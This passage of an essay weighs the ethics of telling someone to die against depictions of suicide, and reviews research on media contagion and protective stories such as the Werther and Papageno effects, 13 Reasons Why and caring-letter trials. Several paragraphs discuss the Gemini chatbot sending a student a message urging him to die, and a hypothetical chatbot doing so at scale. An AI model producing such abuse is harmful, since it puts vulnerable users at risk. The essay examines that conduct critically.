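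By this test, a blackmailer who threatens to publish someone's photographs unless he kills himself has changed the victim's situation and is far from expressing an opinion. Hume's essay does express an opinion. A private message telling someone to die is a weak imperative, which leaves the hearer free to refuse, but it expresses hardly any opinion worth hearing and so has a poor claim to protection.

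### Changing only the address

These examples differ in too many ways to show whether address matters by itself. Imagine that Ruth wants Owen dead and knows that he is in despair. She can leave a film about a suicide playing in the room where he sits every evening, or she can send him a message telling him to die. She correctly believes that either would raise the risk that he kills himself by 10 percentage points. In both cases she targets him, and her intention, her knowledge and the risk are the same.

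Defenders of the risk view would say that the two acts are equally wrong, and that seems close to the truth. The message adds an open insult, but the film is worse in another way, because Owen doesn't know that anybody is acting against him and so can't answer or block the sender, and has no message to show a friend. It would be strange to excuse Ruth because she never addressed him. Under Scanlon's original principle, both acts would raise the same question of whether Owen would be acting on his own judgement or Ruth was exploiting a state in which he could hardly use it.

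Now suppose that Owen is cheerful and hard to upset, and that Ruth knows this but hates him. She can write in her diary that he should die, or she can tell him so in a message. Neither would put him in danger, and he would laugh off the message. He could still reasonably ask her for an apology and an explanation for sending it. If he came across the diary, he might end the friendship, but he could not complain that she had told him to die.

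The second pair supports the standing view. A defender of the risk view could reply that people who send such messages are rarely certain the recipient will shrug them off. That is true of almost every real case, but Ruth is certain, and Owen still seems to have a complaint. One could also count the contempt itself as a harm to Owen, even though it doesn't trouble him, but then the two views would disagree mostly about whether to call the contempt a harm.

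The wrong is real but fairly small. In the second pair, Owen's complaint is about as serious as a complaint about a nasty insult, while in the first pair Ruth is trying to cause his death. Urging a desperate person to die is terrible mostly because of the intention and the danger. The wrong also doesn't depend on the pronoun. If Ruth told a friend that Owen should die, and said it loudly so that Owen would hear, she would be addressing Owen even though she called him "he".

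Whether the law should pursue both wrongs is a separate question. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, in *Hate-Speech Bans are at Odds with Central Principles of Liberalism*, would allow restrictions only on speech that amounts to serious misconduct of a kind people can also commit without communicating. Shouting "Fire" to cause a stampede qualifies because people can cause dangerous disturbances in other ways. Ruth's attempt to cause Owen's death would qualify for the same reason. Her insult to a cheerful Owen would not, because telling him to die requires communication. Howard (2026), in *Setting Fire to Reason*, also separates the moral limits of speech from the laws that should enforce them, because governments may abuse their powers.

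### A film and a message

The views diverge more sharply when many people each run a tiny risk. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A film about a suicide reaches 10 million viewers and adds a risk of death of 1 in 5 million for each. A message telling its reader to die reaches one person and adds a risk of 1 in 10. The number of deaths to expect is the number of people multiplied by the added risk for each:

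Film: 10,000,000 × 1/5,000,000 = 2

Message: 1 × 1/10 = 0.1

| | Film | Message |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 1 |
| Added risk for each person | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths | 2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one death | About 86% | 10% |

The 86 per cent figure assumes that the viewers' risks are independent. The film causes twenty times as many expected deaths as the message, but the message is 500,000 times as dangerous for its recipient as the film is for each viewer. If only 500,000 people saw the film, the expected deaths would be equal.

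On a version of the risk view that counts only expected deaths, the film is much worse than the message. This isn't absurd, because if the film-maker could remove all of the danger by cutting one unnecessary scene, leaving it in would lead to two deaths for almost no benefit. But ten million viewers may get a great deal from the film, whereas the message benefits nobody. Most defenders of the risk view consider these benefits and what the speaker intended. They can condemn the message without hesitation, because nothing is lost by not sending it, but they need to know more about the film before judging it.

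Averages can also mislead, because the risk would not be spread evenly. A risk of 1 in 5 million is roughly what an American takes by driving fifteen miles, and most people would accept that for a film they wanted to see. But if all of the risk fell on 10,000 viewers who were already in crisis, each would run an added risk of 1 in 5,000, and the expected number of deaths would still be two. Those viewers would have a stronger complaint than if they ran only the average risk, even though the film-maker has no idea who they are. The size of these effects is an empirical question, and some stories of people who come through a crisis may lower the risk.

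A defender of the standing view would say that the message certainly wrongs one person, while the film doesn't wrong any viewer by addressing them. That doesn't make preventing the message more important. Almost nobody would let two extra people die to spare one person an insult. The standing view is more useful for explaining whom the recipient can blame, and for what, than for deciding where a regulator should spend limited money.

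Scanlon's original principle would protect the film if the viewers who died had judged suicide worthwhile after watching it. It might also protect the message, which is an implausible result. His later view distinguishes the two because censoring the film would threaten the interests in expression that it serves, whereas a ban on privately urging people to die would threaten very little. The deaths still count, because Scanlon (2011) says a right is justified only if we have reason to accept its bad consequences, and two deaths are among the bad consequences of protecting the film.

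The disagreement is clearer if the message also adds a risk of only 1 in 5 million. A defender of the risk view could then object to little except the sender's malice and the recipient's distress. On the standing view, the sender's claim over the recipient's life would be just as bad as before.

### Cases that fit badly

A film-maker who wants viewers to copy what he depicts is urging them if he means them to recognise that wish. If he hides it, he urges nobody, but he is still trying to cause deaths, and a defender of the risk view would judge him much as they judge Ruth. Scanlon's principle might not protect him either. Godfrey-Smith points out that Scanlon worded it to exclude a recipe for nerve gas, because supplying the means to do harm is different from arguing that the harm is worthwhile. The principle also excludes a depiction that works as a set of instructions, for the same reason.

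A message can also reach the wrong person. Imagine that a man writes to his brother, telling him to die, but sends it by mistake to a colleague whose husband has just died. The brother never sees it, but the man has still tried to wrong him, and failing hardly makes him a better person. If the message had been a request to commit a crime, he might still be guilty of solicitation under the draft code in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 18*. Under that code, it doesn't matter that the intended recipient never gets the message, provided the sender has done everything he planned to do to send it.

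The colleague's position is harder to describe because she reads "you" and takes it to mean her. McDonald (2020) illustrates the general problem with an English murder trial. A boy named Derek shouted "Let him have it", and his companion Christopher opened fire, killing a police officer. The trial depended partly on whether Derek had incited the murder or told Christopher to surrender his gun. The court took it as incitement, and the state hanged Derek in 1953. In the colleague's case, the man told her to die only if the hearer's understanding, rather than the speaker's intention, determines what an utterance is. On either view, the risk to her is the same, and he was careless with something dangerous. Once he notices his mistake, he owes her an immediate explanation, because if he stays silent, he knowingly lets her believe he meant her.

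People sometimes ask others to insult them. The guest of honour at a comic roast has given the speakers permission, so they aren't claiming an authority over him that they lack. The choice view is strongest here, because he chooses both whether to hear the insults and how to respond to them. But permission to mock his haircut doesn't extend to telling him to die, and he can withdraw it halfway through. When a person in despair instead asks a friend, or a chatbot, to confirm that he is worthless, the request is evidence of danger, which on the risk view is a reason to refuse. A defender of the standing view could add, following Thomas Hill's 1973 essay on servility, that people can't waive their basic moral status as they can waive a debt.

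Finally, the speaker may have no intentions at all. If Gemini meant nothing by its message, it demanded nothing and held nobody in contempt, so the wrong that the standing view describes did not occur. A user might still grant a chatbot some of the authority that Langton discusses, for instance after a week of asking it medical questions. The message could then lower his opinion of himself, much as the same message from a doctor would. The choice view provides little defense of the message, since a program with no intentions has no interest in expressing itself and its audience has no reason to want unprompted abuse.

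The risk view shifts attention to the people who built and released the chatbot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's chatbot holds a billion conversations and tells the user to die in one out of every 10 million. That makes 100 messages. If each adds an average risk of 1 in 1,000, because most recipients are in no danger, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, the same as for the single malicious message. Although each recipient sees words that seem meant for him alone, the company is closer to the film-maker, because it chose none of the recipients and exposed a very large number of people to a very small risk. Reddy could reasonably ask Google for an apology, since one from Gemini would not mean anything.

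## Do depictions of suicide cause suicides?

The film example used an invented risk of 1 in 5 million for each viewer. Researchers have been trying to measure the real risks for more than fifty years, and have found that suicides tend to rise in the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide, although journalists who report a death aren't asking anyone to copy it. The evidence on films and television is weaker, and some stories about suicidal people may lower the risk.

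### Werther and the front page

In Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), the young hero kills himself, and young men across Europe reportedly copied him. In 1974, the American sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after reports or portrayals of suicide. His study that year covered 34 suicides that American newspapers reported between 1947 and 1968. He found that suicide rates rose after front-page coverage, as *When severe violence becomes a script* recounts.

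Phillips had only monthly suicide totals, which make it hard to separate the effect of a story from the effects of a season or a recession. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) rated his study at serious risk of bias and left it out of the main analysis. Later researchers had daily or weekly counts and better statistical methods, and most still found a rise after celebrity suicides.

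### News reports

In the newest evidence on news coverage, *How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour* (Marzano, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared 38,595 British news stories about suicide with 278 suspected suicides and 3,050 crisis interventions at one site on the British coast between 2017 and 2023. Because deaths also lead to coverage, the study tested for effects in both directions. Deaths rose immediately after coverage, and the link was stronger for stories that named the place and the method. But the correlations were all below 0.3, so the amount of coverage accounted for less than 9% of the variation in suicidal behaviour at the site.

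The effect was strongest in 2018 and 2019, when newspapers reported most heavily on the site. It was no longer statistically significant from 2020 to 2023, when newspapers published fewer reports with less repetition. Lighter coverage may have done less harm, or the effect may have become too small to detect in a single place.

Researchers still rely on the 2020 review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues for an estimate that covers many countries. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare*, from June 2026, quotes its figures. The review is a meta-analysis, meaning that it combines the results of earlier studies. It found 31 that counted deaths before and after media reports of real suicides and followed the population for no more than two months, and it based its main results on the 20 with only a moderate risk of bias. Most of the 31 were interrupted time series, in which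 researchers use the deaths before a report to estimate the long-term trend and seasonal pattern, project both forward, and compare the projection with the deaths that occurred.

The result is a rate ratio, the observed suicide rate divided by the expected one. A ratio of 1.13 means 113 suicides for every 100 expected.

| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
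|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Anything about suicide | All suicides, per extra article | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The last row measures something different from the first two, which compare periods with and without a celebrity's death. It gives the effect of one additional article, usually on the following day or week. It also combines reports that may do harm with reports that may help, and four of the five studies came from Taiwan or Hong Kong. It therefore doesn't show that ordinary reporting is harmless, and other research suggests that some coverage of unknown people is dangerous. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied clusters of teenage suicides in the United States between 1988 and 1996 and found that clusters were more likely to begin after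 prominent newspaper stories, particularly those that described a method.

A 13% increase is large for a whole population. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compare it with the global financial crisis of 2009, which was associated with a 6% increase, though over a longer period. They couldn't convert their ratio into a risk per person because most of the studies didn't report how common suicide was beforehand. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies estimated 2.6 extra suicides per million people in the month after reports of a celebrity's death. That is 13 times the invented risk for the film's viewers, and it is averaged over the whole population, including people who never saw the news. The estimate may be too high, since the 2020 review found a smaller association.

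The 13% figure may also be too high. Studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the published literature, a sign of publication bias. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* notes that researchers usually choose which celebrities to study and may pick the deaths that seemed to have the greatest impact. Three of the 14 celebrity studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and the estimate fell to 10% when the reviewers kept only the best of the three.

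The effect also varies a great deal from one death to another. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that suicides in South Korea rose by 16.4% within a day of reports of a celebrity suicide. *Suicide mortality in the United States following the suicides of Kate Spade* (Sinyor, Tran and colleagues, 2020) found that American suicides were 4.8% above the expected number after the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died in the same week of 2018. The 13% figure is an average over very different events, so it is not a reliable prediction for the next one.

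### Films and television

Researchers know much less about fiction. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found only 12 usable studies, six of deaths and six of attempts. They rated four at moderate risk of bias and the other eight at higher risk.

One of the older studies concerned *Tod eines Schülers* (*Death of a Student*), a six-part weekly serial that the West German broadcaster ZDF showed in 1981 and again in 1982. The student dies in the first episode, and the later episodes are about why. The repeat let Armin Schmidtke and Heinz Häfner look for the same effect twice. In their 1988 paper, they counted suicides by the method shown over about ten weeks for each broadcast and found an increase.

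Two broadcasts provide stronger evidence than one, because an unrelated event is less likely to coincide with both. But Schmidtke and Häfner counted deaths by only one method, so their count can't show how many of these people would otherwise have died in another way. The 2021 reviewers rated the study at serious risk of bias. They gave the same rating to three other studies of suicide deaths, none of which found an association.

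Keith Hawton and colleagues (1999) studied a November 1996 episode of the BBC hospital drama *Casualty* in which a character nearly dies after a suicide attempt. They found that 49 British emergency departments saw more people who had attempted suicide by the same method in the three weeks after the episode than in the three weeks before. The reviewers considered this study one of the better ones. They combined it with one from a children's hospital in Oklahoma and got a rate ratio of 1.33 for attempts, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 2.09, so the data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a 109% rise. Adding the four weaker studies of attempts gave a ratio of 1.25, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.47. This estimate is more precise but rests on worse evidence.

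The psychologist Christopher Ferguson had concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that fictional suicides have no effect on suicidal behaviour. The 2021 reviewers object that he combined laboratory experiments with population studies, combined deaths with symptoms of depression, and left out several important studies. Their objections are reasonable, but they based their own estimate for deaths, a rate ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.09 to 1.27), on two studies of the same television series.

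### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl called Hannah Baker, on 31 March 2017. Suicide prevention organisations objected that it showed her death explicitly, made asking for help look useless and suggested that her suicide had done other people some good. Netflix later removed the scene of her death.

Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues examined monthly suicides in the United States from 2013 to 2017. They estimated that the rate among 10- to 17-year-olds was 28.9% higher in April 2017 than earlier trends predicted, according to BioEdge's *Release of "13 Reasons Why" associated with increase in youth suicide*. Most of the increase was among boys. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2019) used data going back to 1999 and studied a slightly older group that included 18- and 19-year-olds. They found an increase of 13.3%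 from April to June, according to Techyes' *Another study finds teen suicide rates rose just after 13 Reasons Why*.

*Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) re-examined the same data. Romer doubted that the series explained the April increase among boys, because a story about a girl should have affected girls more and because suicides among boys had already been rising steeply between 2016 and 2017. After removing the national trend, he found that the increase among boys was no greater in April than in March, before anyone could watch the series. Among girls, he found a small rise in April alone, but it was not statistically significant.

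Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the series. According to *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 57% between 2007 and 2018. Both sides allowed for a rising trend, but in different ways, and the difference matters a lot when the trend is steep. In an invented example where 129 boys die by suicide in a month, an analyst who expected 100 deaths would report an increase of 29%, while one who thought the trend had already raised the expected number to 115 would report 12%.

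They also disagree about March. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) defended their result for boys in *Formal Comment*, pointing out that boys account for most suicides at that age and could identify with Hannah's distress. They also argued that publicity before the release could have had an effect. Romer (2020) replied in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that an effect should follow its cause, and that no contagion researcher would expect trailers to be as dangerous as the series.

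For their 2021 meta-analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues reanalyzed their own American figures and those from a Canadian study, treating the month of publicity separately from the months before and after it, and the increase remained. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on how one classifies March, but it doesn't fully answer Romer's objection. Something unrelated to Netflix could have raised the number of deaths in March and continued into April.

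More young people than expected probably died by suicide in the spring of 2017, and the series is a plausible reason. The 28.9% figure is the weakest part of the case because it depends on one month and mostly on deaths among boys. The series may also have helped some viewers. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 studies, found reports that it had reduced stigma and made people more willing to discuss their mental health or seek help. It also found reports of more suicidal thoughts and self-harm among vulnerable viewers.

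### How a description could lead to a death

Researchers have proposed several ways a depiction could cause suicides without urging anyone to act. People may identify with the person who died and feel that what was right for that person could be right for them. They may come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble. They may also learn of a method, or find that a method comes to mind more easily, which psychologists call cognitive availability.

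The evidence for identification is fairly good. In the 2020 review, suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, such as politicians. Ha and Yang found a stronger effect on people of the same gender as the celebrity. Researchers have found no increase when the famous person who died was widely regarded as a villain. The results for *13 Reasons Why* fit less well, since the character who dies is a girl and Bridge and colleagues found the increase mostly among boys.

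According to Albert Bandura's theory of social learning, someone who sees another person rewarded for an act is more likely to copy it than someone who sees that person punished. This explains why prevention organisations worried about the plot of *13 Reasons Why* as well as its most explicit scene. Hannah's death gets her the attention and remorse she couldn't get while alive.

The figures for specific methods support cognitive availability. After the deaths of Spade and Bourdain, suicides by the method reported in the media rose by 14.5%, while suicides by all other methods combined did not rise significantly. If the reports had only changed which method people used, the total would not have risen. But knowledge of a method is probably not the whole explanation. If a method accounts for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% increase in its use raises the total by only 7.5%, less than the average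 rise of 13% after a celebrity's suicide.

All of these processes can occur without a command or the word "you". A reader can identify with Werther whether or not Goethe intended it, and a news report can make a method easier to recall even if the reporter meant to warn people.

### From populations to people

Population studies count deaths but usually don't record whether the people who died had seen the report or film. If teenage suicides rise after a series, the additional deaths could in principle all be among teenagers who never watched it. That is unlikely, but researchers can't rule it out by counting deaths. In the *Casualty* study, Hawton and colleagues used questionnaires as well as hospital counts, but patients may not know what influenced them, and people who have died can't answer.

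Even if a report causes extra deaths, we can't identify them from the figures. Out of 113 suicides, 100 would have been expected anyway. With no other information, the chance that any one of the 113 was an extra death is 13 in 113, or about 12%. This is a rough guide, because a report might also bring forward a death that would have happened later. A family would need a rate ratio above 2 to show from such figures alone that a report more probably than not caused a particular death. A public health official could justify warning newspapers with a much lower ratio, because preventing 13 deaths is worthwhile even if no one can tell which deaths were prevented.

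The average may also hide large differences between people. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite studies of individuals in which stories about suicide worsened mood and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had considered suicide before. As in the version of the film example where all of the risk falls on viewers already in crisis, the added risk for most people may be close to zero.

A work can measurably harm its audience without urging them to do anything. The defence that it was "only a story" may show that a novelist hasn't told readers to die, but it doesn't settle the question of risk. The best evidence of this harm comes from news coverage, and the evidence on fiction is weaker. Still, it would be rash to assume that every reader is protected because a story is fictional.

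### Stories of people who survive

In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues sorted Austrian media reports by content and compared them with suicide rates shortly afterwards. Suicides fell slightly after reports about people who had survived a suicidal crisis. They used the term "Papageno effect" for a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after such stories. Papageno is the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has another choice. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues later tested the same idea with Canadian media in *Is the narrative the message?* (2023), which researchers regard as a replication.

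In September 2024 the singer Jon Bon Jovi helped persuade a woman in Tennessee not to end her life, and the story received wide coverage. The newest study, published by Sangsoo Shin and colleagues in June 2026, compared suicides in the state that month with the number expected from past trends. *From the Editor*, by the psychiatrist Gratzer, reports that there were 106 suicides rather than the expected 136, a fall of 22%. The researchers ran the same analysis for earlier months and for 19 other states. The drop was among the largest in any month, and Tennessee was the only state with a significant fall after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

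The result is encouraging, but it comes from one state and one month. The rescue took place on 11 September, so the monthly total includes the ten days before it. If the whole shortfall of 30 deaths occurred in the remaining 20 days, suicides in that period fell by about a third. That would be an unusually large effect for a news story, so chance may have contributed.

A story about suicidal feelings doesn't always help. In January 2022 the Belgian singer Stromae performed a song about his suicidal thoughts on a French television news programme with more than 7.3 million viewers. According to *The impact of the live broadcast of Stromae's song L'enfer*, hospital admissions for suicide attempts then rose among women aged 20 to 24 but not in the population as a whole, and calls to the national helpline didn't increase. A rise in only one of several groups could be a coincidence. But the song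 is mostly about despair, whereas the reports behind the Papageno effect are about getting through it.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause. Researchers can't ethically show people a film that might lead them to suicide, but they can randomly assign people to read a hopeful story or a neutral one. In the experiment *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), participants saw posts by a fictitious influencer, based on the account of a man who had survived a suicide attempt and now speaks about recovery. MedUni Vienna's *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that such posts had a preventive effect.

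*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of eight trials with 2,350 participants. The hopeful material ranged from newspaper articles to a three-hour documentary, while control groups read or watched something unrelated, such as an article about a local building project. Six of the trials tested first-hand stories of coping with a crisis. In these six, the more vulnerable participants who received the hopeful story scored lower for suicidal thoughts afterwards than vulnerable participants in the control groups. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was −0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.04.

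That is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the hopeful story scored lower than about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Among all participants, including those at low risk, the difference was only −0.06 and could easily have been zero. The researchers found no clear change in people's willingness to seek help. The trials measured thoughts and attitudes for at most four weeks, so they can't show that hopeful stories prevent deaths. In most of them, "vulnerable" meant scoring above average on a questionnaire, which is far from being in immediate danger.

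Nonetheless, the trials found a benefit in the group that harmful stories seem to hurt most. A broadcaster who banned all stories about suicide would remove those that may help these viewers as well as those that may harm them. A writer can instead leave out the method, avoid presenting the death as an achievement, and show a character getting through a suicidal crisis. Whether official guidelines that recommend these choices reduce deaths is a separate question.

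## Does being addressed as "you" change what people do?

Researchers could not ethically test whether telling suicidal people to kill themselves makes them more likely to do it, so the evidence about direct urging to self-harm is indirect. It comes from work such as reaction-time experiments, letters to former psychiatric patients and research on a Rwandan radio station.

An ideal study would address people, urge them to do something harmful and record what they did. It would also give a comparison group the same content without addressing them. The table compares the existing evidence with that standard.

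| Evidence | Urges people to act | The act is harmful | Records what people did | Isolates address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on pronouns and performers | Seldom | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Letters to former patients | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
| A song about a crisis line | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| Crowds that bait suicidal people | Yes | Yes | Only through news reports | No |
| Hate radio in Rwanda | Yes | Yes, to other people | Yes | No |
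| Persuasive conversations with AI | Yes, in some studies | No | In some studies | In part |

The experiments that isolate the effect of being addressed as "you" mostly measure low-stakes outcomes, such as how fast someone recognises a photograph. In the studies where lives were at stake, this form of address was always combined with other possible influences.

### "You" on the page

Tad Brunyé and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on the pronoun itself, in *When You and I Share Perspectives* (2009). As their laboratory explains in *Pronouns and Visual Perspective-Taking*, a later replication report, participants read a short sentence such as "You are peeling the cucumber" and then decided whether a photograph matched it. Some photographs showed the action through the eyes of the person doing it, and others showed that person from outside. Participants were faster with the inside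 view after "you" or "I", and with the outside view after "he".

In a second experiment, participants read a little background before the sentence. They now took the outside view when the sentence used "I", but still put themselves in the actor's place when it used "you". OnFiction (2008), a blog about the psychology of fiction, suggests that the background let readers see the narrator as a separate person. That is harder with "you", at least in a sentence about nobody in particular.

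The effect isn't universal. In a 2016 paper on differences between readers, the same laboratory concluded that people can understand a sentence without taking the character's viewpoint. *Grasping the Agent's Perspective* used a different method and found some support for the effect, since sentences with "you" affected participants' hand movements and sentences with "he" did not. But nobody has suggested that these readers became more likely to perform the actions they read about.

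Research on longer stories mostly leaves out the second person. In *Taking Perspective*, Hartung, Burke and colleagues (2016) compared first-person with third-person fiction and found that readers felt more immersed in the first-person versions but didn't like them any better. In *Readers select a comprehension mode independent of pronoun*, Hartung, Hagoort and Willems (2017) scanned people's brains as they listened to first-person and third-person stories, and found no evidence that the brain handled actions differently between the two. Meng Chen and Robert Bell's 2022 meta-analysis of health stories also compared "I" with "he" or "she", and found small differences at most.

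There is better evidence about "you" from education research. A 2013 meta-analysis by Paul Ginns and colleagues found that students given lessons in a conversational style remembered somewhat more (a standardised mean difference of 0.30) and were better at applying what they had learned (0.54). Even a small change in wording can help. In one set of experiments, Richard Mayer and colleagues replaced "the" with "your" in a dozen places in a short lesson on how the lungs work, and students did better on new problems.

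Those lessons were mostly about neutral subjects. In 2017, Tim Kühl and Steffi Zander found the opposite with a lesson on cerebral haemorrhages, where students who read about "your" brain were worse at applying the material. Worry may have distracted them, or they may have distanced themselves from the subject. The finding is relevant to harmful messages because the pronoun changed how people handled unpleasant content, but learning about a haemorrhage is very different from obeying an instruction.

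The generic "you", which means people in general, also influences people. The psychologist Ariana Orvell describes experiments for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology in which participants heard about the customs of a foreign land. They were more likely to see a behaviour as the correct way to do things if the speaker described it with "you" than with "I", "he" or "she". Orvell's laboratory also reports, in Bryn Mawr College's *How do subtle shifts in perspective shape the way we make sense*, that generic "you" makes arguments more persuasive, especially for open-minded people. So some of the clearest evidence that "you" persuades concerns a "you" that doesn't refer to anyone in particular. It seems to persuade by implying that everyone does the same.

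### Performers who face the viewer

In 1956, the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial interaction" for the feeling of give and take that viewers can have with a television performer who can't see them. In a 2011 experiment by Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn, viewers had a stronger sense of interaction when a performer faced them than when the performer looked to one side. Those who felt it more strongly also felt more bound by the ordinary rules of a social encounter.

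In *The Differential Effects of Direct Address on Parasocial Experience and Identification* (2019), Jonathan Cohen, Mary Beth Oliver and Helena Bilandzic showed viewers clips from the political drama *House of Cards*, either with or without the main character's asides to the camera. They predicted that direct address would make viewers feel more as if they were interacting with the character but would not make them identify with him more, and the results supported this distinction. If address doesn't change identification, any danger it adds to a depiction would have to arise in another way, such as through a feeling of obligation to the speaker.

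Rosaen, Dibble and Hartmann (2019), in *Does the experience of parasocial interaction enhance persuasiveness*, tested whether addressing viewers makes them feel obliged to the presenter. They showed 465 people three short health messages and varied only whether the presenter's body faced the viewer. Facing the viewer increased the sense of interaction, but its effect on the sense of obligation was only marginally significant. It had no significant effect on how persuasive people found the message or on their attitude to the recommended behaviour.

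Viewers who felt more strongly that the presenter was interacting with them were also more persuaded, but this could be because people who liked her both felt closer to her and were more inclined to agree. The randomised comparison is better evidence, and it shows that being addressed made little difference to persuasion. Of the laboratory studies, this one tests the question most directly, because the message contained a request and only the address changed. However, the requests were mild and came from a stranger on a recording.

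### Letters that made no demands

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto thought that a suicidal person might feel less isolated if someone kept in touch and wanted nothing back. *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) reports his test of this idea. Between 1969 and 1974, his team identified 3,005 people admitted to psychiatric hospitals in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. A month after leaving hospital, 843 of them had refused further treatment or dropped out of it. The team randomly assigned 389 of these 843 to receive letters and 454 to receive none.

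Each letter was a few lines long and came from the staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital, usually for two to four hours. A typical one mentioned the patient's stay, said "we hope things are going well for you" and added that the staff would be glad to hear back. Staff typed each letter individually, never repeated the wording and answered anything the patient had written. The schedule was 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often.

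These letters had three of the four features of a harmful direct message. They used "you", they went to chosen people, and the writers knew the recipients' state. They had almost no directive force, because Motto's team carefully avoided suggesting that it wanted any particular information or action. Gemini's message to the student had strong directive force but lacked most of the other features.

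After two years, an estimated 1.7% of the people who received letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of those who did not. This result is well known, but the evidence for it is weaker than that might suggest. The p-value was 0.043 on a one-tailed test, which considers only whether letters help. A test that also allowed for harm would roughly double it, to about 0.09, which most researchers would not call significant. Over the full five years there were 15 suicides in the letter group (3.9%) and 21 in the other group (4.6%), a difference that was not significant and had disappeared by the fourteenth year.

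About a quarter of the recipients wrote back appreciatively, including one who told the sender "You are the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered". Eleven asked for the letters to stop. Some patients or their families asked the project's staff for help getting back into treatment, so the letters may have saved lives by making care easier to reach as well as by making people feel remembered.

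Later trials have had mixed results. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues) combined six randomised trials of similar programmes, with 6,218 participants in total. Recipients made fewer suicide attempts in the first year, but the results for deaths were compatible with either an increase or a decrease. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 trials and found that the odds of another attempt were 28% lower (confidence interval 5% to 46%). This review covers brief psychotherapy and telephone calls as well as letters, so only part of this benefit could come from written messages.

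Results differ more sharply between individual trials. The review *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* lists an Iranian trial in which postcards reduced suicide attempts, and a British trial in which people who received letters and telephone calls came to hospital for self-harm more often than those who did not. The British researchers suggest that the contact may have made people more willing to seek help, in which case more hospital visits would not mean more self-harm.

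The largest study tested sending greeting cards to American veterans who had contacted a crisis line. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, found that 7.7% of recipients attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.8% of similar veterans who got no cards. After statistical adjustment, the hazard ratio was 1.02, where 1 means no difference, and the confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.09 makes a large benefit unlikely. Recipients did use more mental health care. But the researchers did not randomise who got cards. Most of the comparison group had called before the programme began, and the pandemic had changed a great deal between the two periods.

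Reger and colleagues did randomise the signature. Half of the cards came from a clinician and half from a fellow veteran, and the rates of suicide attempts were almost identical in the two groups. Neither signatory had met the recipients, whereas Motto's patients heard from someone who had spent hours listening to them. That might explain why the cards sent to veterans seemed to achieve less.

But messages may not need a personal sender. In *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, researchers followed 804 people who had come to three Sydney hospitals after self-harm, and sent some of them nine automated texts over a year. Over two years, the people who got the texts had 22% fewer repeat episodes than the others. The texts didn't delay the first repeat, so they probably helped mainly by reducing further episodes among people who had already harmed themselves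 again.

None of these results isolates the effect of addressing someone directly. The comparison groups usually received ordinary care and no extra message, so a letter's effect could also come from its kindness, its reminder that help exists, or the mere fact of receiving it. A trial could separate these by sending one group caring letters and another group an equally kind leaflet about people in general. It also seems risky to infer the effects of cruel messages from those of kind ones. A stranger's contempt may do a little harm if a stranger's good wishes do a little good, but the two effects need not be the same size, and no trial can measure the harm.

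### A song with a telephone number

In April 2017 the American rapper Logic released "1-800-273-8255", named after the phone number then used by the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which people now reach on 988. The song depicts a phone call, first from the perspective of a caller who wants to die and then from that of the call-taker, who wants him to live. By the end, the caller wants to live too.

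Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied the song's effects in the *BMJ* in 2021. They used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when it drew most attention, around its release and two televised award ceremonies. During those days the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than past trends predicted, an increase of 6.9%, with a confidence interval from 4.6% to 9.2%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%. The interval for suicides is wide, from 0.8% to 10.1%, so the evidence for extra calls is stronger than the evidence for fewer deaths.

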